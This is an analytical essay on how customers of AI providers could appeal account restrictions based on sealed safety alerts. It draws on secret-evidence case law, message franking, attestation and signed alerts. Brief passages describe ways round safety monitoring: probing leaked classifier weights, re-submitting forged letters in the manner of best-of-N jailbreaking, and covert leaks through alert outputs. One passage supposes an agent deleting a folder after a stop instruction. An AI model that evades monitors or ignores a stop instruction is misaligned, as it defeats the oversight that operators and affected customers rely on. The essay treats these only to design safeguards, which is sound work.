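The US No Fly List bars people from commercial flights if officials suspect they are a terrorist threat. Until 2015, a traveller who complained after an airline turned her away got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that she was on the list. In *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014), the federal district court in Oregon applied the three Mathews factors and found this procedure unconstitutional.

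The Oregon court was particularly concerned about the combination of a low standard of proof and a one-sided record. Officials needed only reasonable suspicion to list somebody, and the traveller could not add useful evidence without knowing what they suspected. Going to court did little to help, because the judge would review the same record. The court mentioned Rahinah Ibrahim, whom the government put on the list by mistake in 2004. The government removed her soon afterwards, but nobody discovered the mistake until 2013, and other records kept causing her trouble. Quoting an earlier decision, the court wrote that unless people know the charge, "simple factual errors may go uncorrected" even when there is an easy explanation. The hospital group's letter is an explanation of this kind.

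The government then changed its procedure and now tells travellers whether they are on the list and which criterion they meet. It may also add an unclassified summary of the evidence. Four of the original plaintiffs stayed on the list and challenged the new procedure in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that people on the list are presumptively entitled to all the reasons and to the original evidence, including anything in their favour. The government may withhold a classified reason or document if disclosure would truly affect national security, but it must reduce the unfairness where it can, for example by providing a summary or showing the material to a lawyer with security clearance.

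The four plaintiffs, who had been unable to fly for more than nine years, still lost. The government had told one of them only that it was worried about a trip he made to Yemen in 2010. The judges read the classified file themselves and concluded that he could not safely be told more. They thought further disclosure would have made no difference for the others, since the government had generally revealed its main reasons. The ACLU (2019), which represented the men, said the decision let the government "hide behind overblown secrecy claims".

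An April 2026 decision gave another traveller, a US citizen named Saad bin Khalid, even less. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Opinion About the No Fly List* (2026) reproduces much of the judgment. The summary he received mentioned an association with an unnamed terrorist organisation and doubts about his candour in a 2012 FBI interview, when he was 16 or 17. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the procedure was adequate, partly because he could travel by other means. An AI provider could similarly argue that a restricted customer can use other AI services. But the judges also examined the secret record and found that it supported his listing. If the security firm sued, its provider would have no such record to give the judge.

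### The duty to give the gist

British courts developed a different safeguard, the special advocate. This is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the person who may not see it. The senior judge Sir Anthony Clarke described the role in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009). Special advocates take instructions from the person only before they see any secret material. They then consider whether to ask for more documents or for a gist, a summary the person may see, and they test the evidence in front of the judge.

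The order of these steps causes a serious problem. If the secret file says that the person met a terrorist on a certain Tuesday, the advocate learns this only after she has spoken with him, too late to ask in that conversation where he was. A person who knows nothing about the accusation would not know to tell her about that day.

In A and Others v United Kingdom, decided in February 2009, the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreigners whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. It held that a special advocate could not do the job properly unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. Some detainees did, because the government had disclosed specific claims, such as meetings with named suspects on particular dates. For others, the government had disclosed only general assertions and kept the decisive evidence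 secret, and the court found those proceedings unfair.

Four months later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, adopted the same rule for control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews on terrorism suspects without a trial. According to the Inner Temple Library's summary of *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the suspect must know enough "to enable him to give effective instructions to the special advocate". Nine judges heard the case, which was their court's second attempt to define the minimum, according to UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others*. Judges still had to decide how much was enough in each case. By October 2009, Collins was considering, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AS*, whether another suspect needed to know more.

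The CJEU set a similar minimum in ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department in 2013. Britain had refused entry on security grounds to a man with French and Algerian nationality. The court held that the government must in any event tell him the essence of those grounds, although it could keep some of the evidence secret.

In July of the same year, the CJEU decided Kadi II, the second appeal concerning Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because he was on a United Nations list of terrorism suspects. The case is unusually close to sealed monitoring because the EU had acted on a summary of reasons from a UN committee. When Kadi disputed the summary, the EU produced no evidence to support it. The court held that the authority must show that its reasons are well founded, and that judges must disregard any reason that the material before them does not sufficiently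 support. Most of the reasons were specific enough for Kadi to answer, but he won because the EU had supported none of them with evidence.

### Which remedies carry over

In most of these cases, the government knew the evidence and the affected person did not. Under sealed monitoring, the person has the records but may not know which ones triggered the alert or which rule they seemed to break.

| | What the decision-maker has | What the affected person has | Who can test the evidence |
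|---|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | The whole file | A summary at most | A judge, in private |
| British control order | The whole file | At least the gist | A special advocate and a judge |
| Kadi II | A summary from the UN | The same summary | Nobody, since the EU produced no evidence |
| Houston teachers | A score | The score and a general description of the method | Nobody |
| The security firm | Category and severity | Its own records and the alert | The firm, if it knows which sessions matter |

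Of the due process protections for secret evidence, the duty to give the gist of the case applies best to account restrictions. Governments withhold evidence to protect informants and methods, but the security firm's testers wrote the questions themselves, so a list of the flagged sessions would reveal no one else's secrets. The list would reveal something about the detection rule, but the Ninth Circuit's approach to classified evidence offers a reasonable compromise: the provider could withhold its exact thresholds and still name the sessions, the dates and the kind of attack suspected. The label "Cyber misuse, high" on its own is the kind of general assertion that the European Court of Human Rights found inadequate.

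In the no-fly cases, courts could accept summaries with very little detail because a judge reviewed the evidence privately. A provider whose staff may not read the evidence can give a judge only the alert, so private review cannot make up for a lack of detail in its summaries. It should therefore give its customers more detail than the US government gives travellers. The Ninth Circuit also expected a witness with personal knowledge to explain to the court what the government had withheld, but nobody at the provider has personal knowledge of the sessions.

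An ordinary special advocate would be of limited use. She could examine the provider's thresholds on the firm's behalf, which might help if the dispute was about the rule. For disputes about the sessions, the useful role is an independent reviewer who reads the firm's records and gives the provider only a conclusion. This reviewer could question the firm at any point, which a special advocate cannot do once she has seen the secret file.

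The rule from Kadi II is the most attractive for an innocent customer and the hardest for a provider to accept. If an accusation fails whenever the accuser cannot produce evidence, every restriction that rests on a sealed alert fails as soon as the customer objects. A criminal would only have to deny everything and withhold his records. The EU could have asked the UN for more information, but the provider has promised its customers that it cannot read the evidence.

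A workable version would weigh the customer's silence according to how specific the notice was. If the provider has named the sessions and asked a specific question, it can reasonably count a refusal to show anything against the customer, unless he has a good reason. If it has sent only a category and a severity, his silence means very little, because he may not know what to explain. A penetration tester who owes her client confidentiality has a good reason to withhold the sessions, but she could probably produce the letter or ask the client to confirm the job.

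The provider could easily add warnings like Wisconsin's to each alert, noting that the software may not have processed the customer's authorisation and whether anyone has measured its error rate on security firms. The employee might still ignore them because of automation bias. The stronger rule from the same case, that a score nobody can examine must not be the sole basis for a decision, would help the firm more. But the provider would then need another ground for a permanent restriction, such as a failure to answer a specific notice.

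Courts in secret-evidence cases could also assume that the government had acted on the file it gave them. The security firm would be supplying evidence in its own defence, and could delete an incriminating session or write a convincing letter afterwards. A provider that has kept no copy needs a way to tell whether the records it receives are the ones its software processed.

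## How a restricted user can appeal by revealing its own records

The security firm begins its appeal by searching its own files, because the provider has none. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that under OpenAI's arrangement, the vendor has the alert but the customer has the records of the case. He thinks zero data retention moves the work of investigating an incident to the customer without reducing it.

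### A notice the firm can answer

The director cannot search nine days of work by three people for "cyber misuse, high". OpenAI's related alerts about AI agents at least include a request number, but OpenAI's published format has no field for the severity, the rule or the period in question. A notice that the firm could answer would look more like this:

| Item | In the firm's case | Why the director needs it |
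|---|---|---|
| Rule | Preparing unauthorised access to another organisation's systems | Shows that permission is the point in dispute |
| Category and severity | Cyber misuse, high | Shows how serious the accusation is |
| Time window | 3–11 November | Shows which job and which testers it concerns |
| Record identifiers | Requests 18, 64 and 103 | Lets her open the right sessions |

The provider could send all of this without reading anything. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's implementation guide by the consultancy Convective, reports that OpenAI keeps an index of the stored records and a reference to each one's location. OpenAI could therefore probably supply the identifiers. The identifiers would also show a real attacker which questions led to his detection, so the provider might send them only to the firm's registered security contact.

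The notice also has to reach the firm. A customer needs an OpenAI access key for the same project to fetch one of the agent alerts. If misuse alerts work the same way and the restriction disables the firm's keys, the firm may not be able to fetch the alert that explains the restriction. Emailing the full notice would avoid this.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. A notice based on a sealed alert should be worded at least as cautiously, since nobody at the provider has examined the conduct.

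### From the notice to a restored account

With the identifiers, the director can search the firm's ordinary logs, if it keeps any, and the storage that the safety software uses. According to Convective, when a classifier refers an interaction for checking, or a sampling rule selects it, the software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage. Once the customer has turned on its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the stored text. That wording leaves open whether the customer's key alone is enough.

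The safety store is a poor substitute for ordinary logs because it holds only referred and sampled interactions. If a tester had asked the model to summarise the hospital group's letter in request 5, no classifier would have had a reason to refer such a harmless request. The firm might then find its best evidence only in its own logs.

In her first reply, the director can send only the letter, the name of a contact at the hospital group, and the three flagged requests with the model's answers. She removes server names and details of any flaw the hospital group has not yet fixed. A provider employee with authority to lift the restriction then calls the hospital group, using a number from its public website instead of the one in the letter, and asks whether it hired the firm.

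If the answer is yes, the provider should reopen the account, mark the alert as false and reverse any blocks on the three testers. OpenAI's ordinary abuse-monitoring logs may contain classifier outputs as well as customer content, and an uncorrected "high" could count against the firm again next month. The provider should also record that the firm has permission to test these systems until the job ends, because otherwise the software will probably flag the tenth day of work for the same reason as the first nine. Finally, it should delete what the firm sent.

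### Showing that the records are the ones the software processed

A phone call can confirm the letter but not the session records. The firm could reword or delete a damaging question before sending them, so an honest firm needs a way to show that it hasn't.

Encrypted messaging services had a similar problem. The company running the service can't read the messages, so when a user reports an abusive one, it can't tell whether anybody sent it. Facebook introduced a solution called message franking in its encrypted Secret Conversations, according to *Outside Looking In* (2022). The survey *SoK* (2022) credits Grubbs and colleagues (2017) with the first academic study of the method.

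*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) describes how a recipient can report an encrypted message so that the company can verify it. The sender's app sends a commitment to the message along with the encrypted text. The company cannot open the commitment, but it adds a tag, calculated with its own secret key, that ties the commitment to the sender. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks it against the commitment. To report the message, the recipient sends the company the text, the key that opens the commitment, and the tag, and the company checks that they all match.

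The method has to provide receiver binding, which stops a user from reporting a message that nobody sent, and sender binding, which stops anyone from sending a message that the recipient cannot report. Facebook's first design did not provide sender binding, and *SoK* describes an attack in which reports of an abusive attachment failed.

For sealed monitoring, the safety software could make the commitments itself, because it processes readable text. For each request it would take the request number *n*, the text of the request and answer *m*, and a fresh random number *r*, and calculate

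c = H(n, m, r)

where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. The provider would keep *n* and *c*. The firm would keep *m* and *r*, with a copy of *c* so that the provider could not quietly replace it. The random number prevents an employee from guessing at the content. Without it, she could calculate the code for a likely question and see whether it appeared in the log.

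Suppose the three testers sent 120 requests during the nine days. The table shows five of these requests, with invented codes much shorter than real ones.

| Request | Content, held by the firm | Code, held by the provider | Part of the alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Summary of the hospital group's letter | 9b04 | No |
| 18 | Flaw in the remote-login software | e27a | Yes |
| 64 | Keeping a remote connection open | 41cd | Yes |
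| 71 | Question about another server | c83f | No |
| 103 | Security products that would detect the connection | 07f6 | Yes |

The firm sends the text and random numbers for requests 5, 18, 64 and 103. The provider recalculates the four codes and finds that they match. If the director had changed one word of request 64, its code would no longer be 41cd. The code for request 5 dates from before the alert, so the firm cannot have invented the letter after losing its account. A criminal could still have pasted in a forged letter on the first day, so the provider needs to make the phone call.

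The equivalent of sender binding here is a rule that the software must never base an alert on a request the firm cannot open. The firm should therefore receive each random number together with the model's answer. Namavari and Ristenpart reject designs in which both sides of a conversation must help with a report, because a hostile party could go offline. A provider that released the numbers only after an appeal began could similarly delay the appeal.

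An independent reviewer or a court can't check Facebook's kind of tag, because only the company has the secret key, and the company could also produce a false tag. A digital signature would solve this because anyone can check it with a public key. But *SoK* considers the main challenge of message franking to be providing accountability while preserving deniability, which means that a sender can still plausibly deny a message to outsiders. A thief who stole the firm's signed records could prove to anyone that the hospital group's security flaws were real, so the firm might prefer tags that only the provider and a named reviewer can check.

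OpenAI's announcement of Private Safety Processing doesn't mention commitments. The system's encrypted store might provide some of the same protection if the encryption detects tampering and the customer cannot produce a valid record without OpenAI's key. The customer could then delete a stored record but not rewrite it, and OpenAI's index would show that a record was missing. This protection would cover only referred and sampled requests.

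### Why genuine records can still mislead

Request 71 might concern a server at a different hospital, which the letter does not cover. The software did not have the letter, so it had no reason to single out that request. If the firm left it out of the appeal, the four records it sent would still match their codes. The provider would then restore the account of a firm that had prepared an attack on a hospital that had not hired it.

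The same thing can happen in messaging. Namavari and Ristenpart give the example of Alice, who reports genuine messages from a conversation with Bob but omits an early one. Bob's reply to the omitted message then seems to mock something sad that Alice wrote later.

Their solution is to have the company count the messages as they pass through and include the count in its tags. A moderator can then see where a report has gaps and how many messages are missing from each. In the firm's appeal, the request numbers would show the same thing. The provider would know that the firm had withheld 116 of its 120 requests, including the 38 between requests 64 and 103. It would not know what the withheld requests were about, and most may well concern other clients.

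The provider could ask for a random sample of the missing requests, but this would usually miss a single bad one. If only request 71 is incriminating, a sample of 10 out of 116 has about a 9% chance of including it. If 20 of the 116 were incriminating, the chance of finding at least one would be about 86%. Sampling can therefore expose a firm that spends much of its time on crime, though the firm would have to reveal ten confidential records. It would be better to ask for all the requests that mention the same kind of system, or for the whole sessions containing the flagged requests.

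Sometimes the order of events is disputed as well, for example when the software reports that an agent ignored an instruction to stop. Suppose a user sends "stop" and the agent deletes a folder, both at 10:02. The agent disobeyed only if it received the instruction before deleting the folder. Even precise timestamps cannot settle this, because a message sent before the deletion may arrive after it. Namavari and Ristenpart's design counts sent and received messages separately for each side, so the records would show whether the instruction had arrived before the deletion.

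### Four possible reviewers

Somebody still has to decide whether the records describe a penetration test or an attack. Four candidates could realistically do this, and the provider could use more than one.

| Reviewer | What it sees | Likely bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff, after consented disclosure | What the firm sends, plus the rule and the alert | Towards the alert, or towards keeping a large customer | Staff time; the firm gives up some confidentiality |
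| Customer's own staff | All the records and their background, but not the detection rule | Towards the firm, or against an unpopular employee | Little for a bank, a lot for a small firm |
| Independent cleared reviewer | The firm's records and, if the provider agrees, the rule | Towards whoever pays or provides repeat work | Fees and delay |
| Second automated check inside a TEE | All the records and any new evidence, with no human reading them | The same mistakes as the first check | Cheap for each case, expensive to build |

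The provider's staff can restore the account, which is a great advantage. If they also read the sessions, the appeal includes human review in the strict sense. But they work for the company that will be blamed if the firm turns out to be criminal, and they start with an alert marked "high" severity. Having the reviewer read the records and write down her opinion before she sees the severity would be a sensible precaution. Access logs, which Anthropic already offers to eligible organisations for retained data, could show the firm who opened its records.

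The customer's own staff know the most, and at regulated businesses they are already cleared to see the records, which is why Anthropic sends its flags to them. This is probably the best arrangement for a bank with a separate security department, but the security firm's director would be judging her own company. The provider might still accept a signed statement from her, with serious consequences if it proved false, as enough to lift a temporary block while somebody else investigated.

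If the firm's contract with the hospital group forbids it to show the records to an AI company, an independent reviewer suits the firm best. The reviewer could read everything, call the hospital group and tell the provider only that the work was authorised. Her conclusion will matter only if the provider promises in advance to follow it, or at least to give reasons if it does not. If she charges $2,000 a day and needs two days, a bank could easily pay, but the $4,000 fee may be more than the firm lost from the restriction. The provider could pay whenever the alert proved false, which would also give it a reason to reduce false flags.

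The one real strength of a second automated check is completeness, since it could compare all 120 requests with the systems listed in the letter and find request 71 without any person reading the other clients' work. The firm could use remote attestation to check which program would receive its records. But the program cannot call the hospital group, and a criminal could keep rewriting a forged letter until one version passed, much as in best-of-N jailbreaking, so the provider would have to limit the number of attempts. Passing this check could reasonably end a temporary block, but a firm that fails should always be able to appeal to a person, because otherwise it would lose its account on the decisions of two programs alone.

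For the security firm, the best sequence is probably an automated check within minutes, followed by a person at the provider reading the firm's records. If the firm can't show the provider its records, the independent reviewer can read them instead.

### Privacy as the price of an appeal

The firm bought a sealed service to keep its clients' secrets from the provider, but it may now have to reveal them to correct the software's mistake. An innocent customer must choose between recovering its account and keeping its records confidential, while a guilty one loses nothing by refusing to appeal.

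The records a restricted user would have to reveal often contain other people's secrets. A hospital's records concern its patients, and a law firm's concern its clients, who may never have heard of the AI provider. In the United States, if a lawyer voluntarily shows an outsider communications with a client, the client may lose legal privilege, which protects those communications from disclosure in court. The organisations with the strongest reasons to buy a sealed service are therefore the least able to appeal this way.

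*Outside Looking In* argues that message franking does not break the confidentiality of an encrypted conversation, because one of the participants explicitly chooses to reveal the message. This argument is convincing when someone reports a threat. It is less convincing when a firm will lose its tools in the middle of a job unless it reveals its records. The hospital group also made no such choice, since it is not one of the participants.

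Records may also lose their protection once they reach the provider. When The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, asked a court to make the company keep user content indefinitely, OpenAI told customers that the demand affected ordinary API content but not zero data retention (ZDR) endpoints. Session records emailed for an appeal don't go through a ZDR endpoint, so a similar order might cover them even though it would not have covered the original requests. To reduce this risk, the customer could let the reviewer read the records in the customer's own cloud storage, with access that ends after a few days, instead of sending a copy.

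The usual reply to the privacy objection is that the firm can redact its records. It can do this and still prove that they are genuine if the software commits to each part of a record separately. With the simple commitment above, deleting a server's name changes the code just as a dishonest edit would. Suppose instead that the software divides request 64 into four parts, calculates a code for each, and calculates a final code from those four. If the server's name is in the third part, the firm reveals the other three parts with their random numbers, but only the code for the third. The provider can still calculate the final code and confirm that nothing else has changed. Namavari and Ristenpart mention existing franking schemes that let users reveal only parts of messages.

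Redaction works well when the hidden details have nothing to do with the accusation. A doctor accused of biological misuse, for example, can remove the patient's name and leave the question about the infection. But sometimes the reviewer needs to see the confidential details to judge the accusation. If a law firm is defending somebody accused of writing malicious software, its associates' questions about that software are both privileged and the activity that seemed suspicious, so removing them would leave nothing to judge. The firm could instead use an independent reviewer who owes it a duty of confidentiality, or offer evidence from outside the records, such as proof that it represents the defendant.

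The privacy objection is a good reason not to demand complete records from everyone who appeals, but a weaker reason to refuse every request for evidence, because many disputes depend on one fact that the customer can prove by revealing very little. The security firm needs to prove that the hospital group hired it, and it may be able to do so without showing any sessions. The provider should ask for that proof first and request sessions only if real doubt remains.

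### Expired records and stolen passwords

A firm may receive notice of an alert after the relevant records have expired. If records expire after 30 days, the software could link a request from 1 November with one from 30 November, but the first record would be gone by the time the provider sends its notice on 3 December. The commitment would then be useless because the firm would have no record to check against it. The best solution is for the software to extend the life of every record it uses as soon as it raises an alert. This would not give the provider a copy, because the records are in the firm's own storage. If the provider fails to extend a record's life, it should not hold the missing record against the firm. A firm that deletes records after receiving the notice has a much weaker excuse.

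If a firm's credentials were stolen, showing the flagged requests would only make it look guilty, because the records are genuine and show an attack. Anthropic has found that some attempted misuse involved credentials taken from its enterprise customers. Suppose a thief uses a tester's access key to plan a break-in to a bank's network. The attack is real, but the firm isn't responsible for it. To show this, the firm needs evidence about who sent the requests, such as login times, network addresses, or proof that the tester was on a flight. Gaps in the firm's ordinary logs can also help. If the provider lists 40 requests that never passed through the firm's own software, somebody else probably sent them, although a dishonest tester could also have bypassed the software.

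The right remedy would be to cancel the stolen key without restricting the rest of the firm. OpenAI recommends its coded user identifiers partly because they make one person's misuse less likely to disrupt access for the whole organisation. They work better against a careless employee than against a thief, because they are optional and the customer's software supplies them. Somebody with a stolen key could leave them out or copy another user's.

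### An accused employee and a chat that left no record

When the alert goes only to the customer, the person accused may have nobody to appeal to. Suppose a bank receives a Safety Case about an analyst and suspends him. The bank has the alert and all the records, and it decides whether he keeps his job. One customer in Anthropic's announcement welcomes having control over what happens after a detection, but here that control belongs to the analyst's accuser. The bank could show him three suspicious questions and leave out the email in which his manager had asked for the research.

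Commitments would help him only if he could get the list of request numbers. He could then point out that the bank had shown him only 3 of 50 requests and ask for the surrounding ones. The bank should give him the same kind of notice the provider owes the security firm, and let him see his own sessions unless this would endanger an investigation. Somebody outside the team that suspended him should decide his appeal. Because its software flagged him, the provider could require this in its contract, although it could hardly check whether the bank complied.

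A user of Meta's Incognito Chat has no record to reveal, and neither does Meta. Suppose the software blocks a nurse after she asks several questions about overdoses. The conversation disappears when she leaves the chat, and Meta has neither an alert nor a commitment. When the block begins, her phone could offer to save an encrypted copy of the conversation with a signed receipt from the software, and she could then send both to a reviewer. The phone should save the copy only if she agrees, because anyone who later unlocked it might find the conversation, and avoiding that is one reason people use a disappearing chat. Without such a copy, no appeal can establish what happened, so the fairest rule for a service that keeps no evidence is to limit its automatic blocks to short ones that end without an appeal.

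## How attestation and cryptographic proofs show which program decided

A signed receipt would help the nurse only if she could find out which program had signed it. Similarly, commitments can prove that request 64 is genuine, but the security firm has only the provider's word that the usual safety software produced its alert, "cyber misuse, high". An employee could have typed it, or the provider could run a stricter version of the software on security firms. The firm also has to trust that only the category and severity left the machine.

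Remote attestation can replace some of this trust with evidence that the firm's own computer can check.

### From a program to a signed report

When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software that loads into the TEE. The resulting short code is the software's measurement, and changing one character of the program changes it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last revised in October 2026, describes a chain of such checks. AMD's security processor measures the first programs to load. Those programs contain the expected hash of the operating system's files, and the operating system checks each application before running it, so the first measurement fixes most of what runs later.

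Before a user's phone sends any messages, it sends a random number, called a challenge. The software in the TEE creates a new key pair for the connection and keeps the private key secret. The chip then signs a report that ties together the measurement, the challenge and the public key.

The phone checks the chip's certificate against a root key from AMD, which Meta built into the app. This shows that a genuine AMD chip signed the report. The phone also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent. Finally, it compares the measurement with an entry in a public log of approved software, which Cloudflare maintains and signs. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing. Otherwise, it encrypts the user's request so that only this TEE can decrypt it.

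A business could put its customer-managed key behind the same checks. The security firm's key server would release the key only to a TEE running logged software, so the provider could not quietly point a different program at the stored sessions. A simplified record of one check might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | What the firm's computer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 7c1e | The public log contains the same code |
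| Chip and patch level | Chip 5082, level 24 | The maker's certificate confirms both, and level 24 is recent enough |
| Challenge | 90af | It is the number the firm has just sent |
| Public key | b3d8 | The firm encrypts its data for this key only |
| Log entry | No. 8214, 30 October | The log operator signed it, and it has not expired |
| Chip's signature | 2f6a | It covers all the fields above |

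Omitting one check can make the others useless. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives examples from the security company's prelaunch review of Meta's system. The signed reports did not include a challenge, so an attacker who had broken into one TEE once could have reused its report indefinitely on a fake server. The app also relied on the chip's firmware to report its own patch level, which compromised firmware could have falsified.

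Meta has fixed both faults, along with a third that matters more for accountability. Its software loaded some configuration files after the chip took the measurement. An insider could have used those files to run other code while the measurement still matched the log, so a valid attestation would have identified the wrong program.

### Signing the alert as well as the machine

Even if the firm knows which software is running, an employee could change an alert after it leaves the TEE. The software should therefore sign each alert before sending it. In symbols, the signature would be

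s = Sign(k; c, p, t, R, y, d)

where k is a private signing key that exists only inside the TEE, and the chip's report vouches for the matching public key. The other letters stand for the classifier (c), the policy (p), the threshold (t), the records (R), the result (y) and the date (d). In the firm's case they might be:

| Part of the alert | Signed value |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 41, hash 5e90 |
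| Policy | Cyber policy of 1 October, hash a27c |
| Threshold | Commitment 61fb |
| Records | Requests 18, 64 and 103, with codes e27a, 41cd and 07f6 |
| Result | Cyber misuse, high |
| Date | 11 November |

If an employee changed "medium" to "high" or added request 71 to the list, the signature would no longer match. The provider also couldn't claim during the appeal that a newer and better classifier had raised the alert. The signature would help with the European right to an explanation, since the CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to describe the procedure it had actually applied. It would establish which procedure was used, but somebody would still have to explain that procedure.

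The threshold needs a commitment for the same reason the session records do. If thresholds run from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, anyone could recover the threshold from an ordinary hash by trying all 101 values. With a commitment, the provider can keep the threshold from the public but open it for a judge, who can then confirm that this threshold was in force on 11 November.

Parts of this design already exist. Meta's log has a separate section for the "thresholds for integrity checks" that its software uses, so the log shows a change of threshold even if the program stays the same. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a TEE that hashes an AI model and a set of tests, runs the tests and then attests to both hashes.

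A signature is of limited use if only the provider can check it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys what AI companies document about such features, describes a signature that Anthropic attaches to Claude's reasoning. When a customer sends the reasoning back in a later request, Anthropic can verify that Claude generated it. But the survey found no public documentation of the key infrastructure, so an outside reviewer has no documented way to verify it. If Anthropic signed safety alerts this way, it could detect when a customer had altered one, but the customer could not detect an alteration by Anthropic. OpenAI doesn't mention a signature in its announcement of Private Safety Processing.

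### False alerts with valid signatures

In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, the software raised 1,095 alerts, about 1,000 of them false. A TEE would produce a valid signature for each of the 1,095, because attestation is evidence only that particular code ran on a genuine chip, not that the code is accurate or the rule fair. If the policy treated every question about remote access as an attack, the software would apply that policy and the results would still carry valid signatures.

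The signature also covers only the alert, not the restriction the firm is complaining about. An employee could cut the firm off after a "low" alert, or without any alert, and nothing inside the TEE would prevent it. The provider could program its account system to reject safety restrictions that lack a valid signed alert, but customers would then need evidence that the account system does this. Including the signed alert in every notice of restriction would be simpler, and a customer who received a notice without one could ask why it was missing.

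The provider might also respond to an alert by removing a customer's access to the best model without telling the customer. Attestation would not reveal this. If the software numbered each customer's alerts and sent copies to the customer's own storage, the customer would at least notice that alert 8 was missing when alert 9 arrived after alert 7.

A matching measurement also does not show that the program keeps the firm's sessions private. Somebody has to examine the program to find out what it sends. Meta's software, for example, may send web searches out of the TEE in plain text when the AI needs current information. Meta limits each search to 100 characters and each user prompt to five searches, shows users the searches and lets them turn the feature off. A safety program that attached 100 characters of the firm's sessions to every alert would also pass attestation if the provider had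 logged the program.

A fixed format makes such leaks much harder. With 20 categories and four severity levels, there are 80 possible alerts, so one alert can carry at most log₂(80), or about 6.3, bits of information, which is less than one typed character. A dishonest program could still leak nearly 800 characters over 1,000 alerts, so the program should also limit how many it sends. Meta restricts its error logs in a similar way. Only messages on an approved list may leave the TEE, and the list is part of the measured software, so Meta can't extend it without changing the measurement.

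An observer can sometimes learn something from encrypted traffic too. If only flagged requests produce an extra message, anyone watching the network can tell which requests the software flagged. Meta says it designed its system so that even the size of the traffic to its classifiers reveals nothing. This matters less for a system that reports to the provider anyway, but the firm might not want its cloud company to know that it is under suspicion.

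### What a public log can catch

The log is the firm's main protection against a special version of the software. If the provider wrote a stricter classifier for security firms, it would have to log that version, or the firm's key server would refuse to release the key. Researchers watching the log would see the extra version and could ask what it was for.

This works only if everybody sees the same log. A dishonest operator could show the firm an entry and hide it from everyone else. Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single top hash represents the whole log. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that one of them is included. To detect a dishonest operator, people have to compare their top hashes. If two people have different top hashes for a log of the same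 length, they have proof that the operator showed them different logs.

Meta's log is "a simple log maintained by a third party", according to the white paper, and does not use a Merkle tree. Cloudflare, the third party, gives each entry a timestamp and a number that increases by one, and anyone can fetch the latest entries. Trail of Bits listed the reliance on one honest party among its findings. Cloudflare has little obvious reason to help Meta cheat, so this is much better than a log that Meta ran alone, but the protection depends on Cloudflare's independence rather than a mathematical guarantee.

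Meta routes requests anonymously, which largely prevents it from steering a chosen person to a chosen machine. An AI provider that serves businesses knows which requests come from the security firm, because it bills the firm. It could therefore direct the firm to an unusual version that was properly logged, perhaps under a vague name. The firm could detect this by comparing its measurements with those of other customers. A better rule would require the provider to state in the log which group of customers each version serves.

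### Secret weights

A hash of a classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, shows whether two customers faced the same classifier, but not how that classifier treats penetration testers. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private but logs their hashes. It promises eligible researchers access to the code and says the private files contain no code. This division makes sense for checking whether messages can leak, but it hides what matters most to someone who has lost an account, because the same code could run a lenient classifier or a harsh one.

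Providers have good reasons to keep a safety classifier's weights secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in a joint paper on confidential computing for AI, treat protecting the model as a separate requirement from protecting users' data. Anyone who obtained the classifier's weights could also test attacks on it privately until one worked. As a compromise, a reviewer bound by confidentiality could examine the weights, or test them inside a TEE, and publish her findings with their hash. The firm could then check that the classifier identified in its alert was the one she had examined.

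*Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a May 2026 commentary that welcomes Meta's design, is sceptical about attesting a classifier that would pass flagged messages to human reviewers. It argues that such a classifier has no stable rule book because its results change with phrasing, context and "silent model updates". It is right about phrasing, and a customer can't predict from a hash whether an honest question will be flagged. Its point about updates is weaker, because they are no longer silent if the provider has to log each version and name it in each alert. Attestation still provides the evidence about a past decision that an appeal needs.

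### Frequent updates and builds that outsiders cannot repeat

Meta releases a new base image for its TEEs about once a week, and old ones expire after some weeks. Models change less often and last for months. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each signature on that list expires after 24 hours. This is good security practice because an old version may have a known flaw.

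This causes trouble for an appeal. If a provider updated its safety software weekly, any nine-day period would include at least one change. The firm's first session might have gone through version 40 and its last through version 41, and the signed alert would need to name both. By the time a reviewer was ready to rerun the software, both versions might have expired. Meta archives each release for researchers before logging it. An AI provider should do the same with its classifiers and keep every version for as long as customers can contest its alerts.

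Meta may also withhold a release's files from outsiders, typically for up to 90 days, if the release fixes a flaw that a supplier has not yet announced. This is a reasonable way to protect other users of the flawed component, but with weekly releases, about a dozen versions could process people's messages before an outsider could examine the first.

Once researchers have the files, they still have to establish what the program does. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into the binary that runs. With a reproducible build, anyone can repeat the translation and get the same binary, so a researcher can read the source code and confirm from the matching hash that it produced the binary that ran. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not do this with Meta's images, and in 2026 it still described full reproducibility as challenging. Without reproducible builds, researchers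 have to work out what the program does from the binary itself, which is slow and easy to get wrong. A provider could plausibly hide an extra output in such a program for some time.

### How Apple's and Meta's systems have fared

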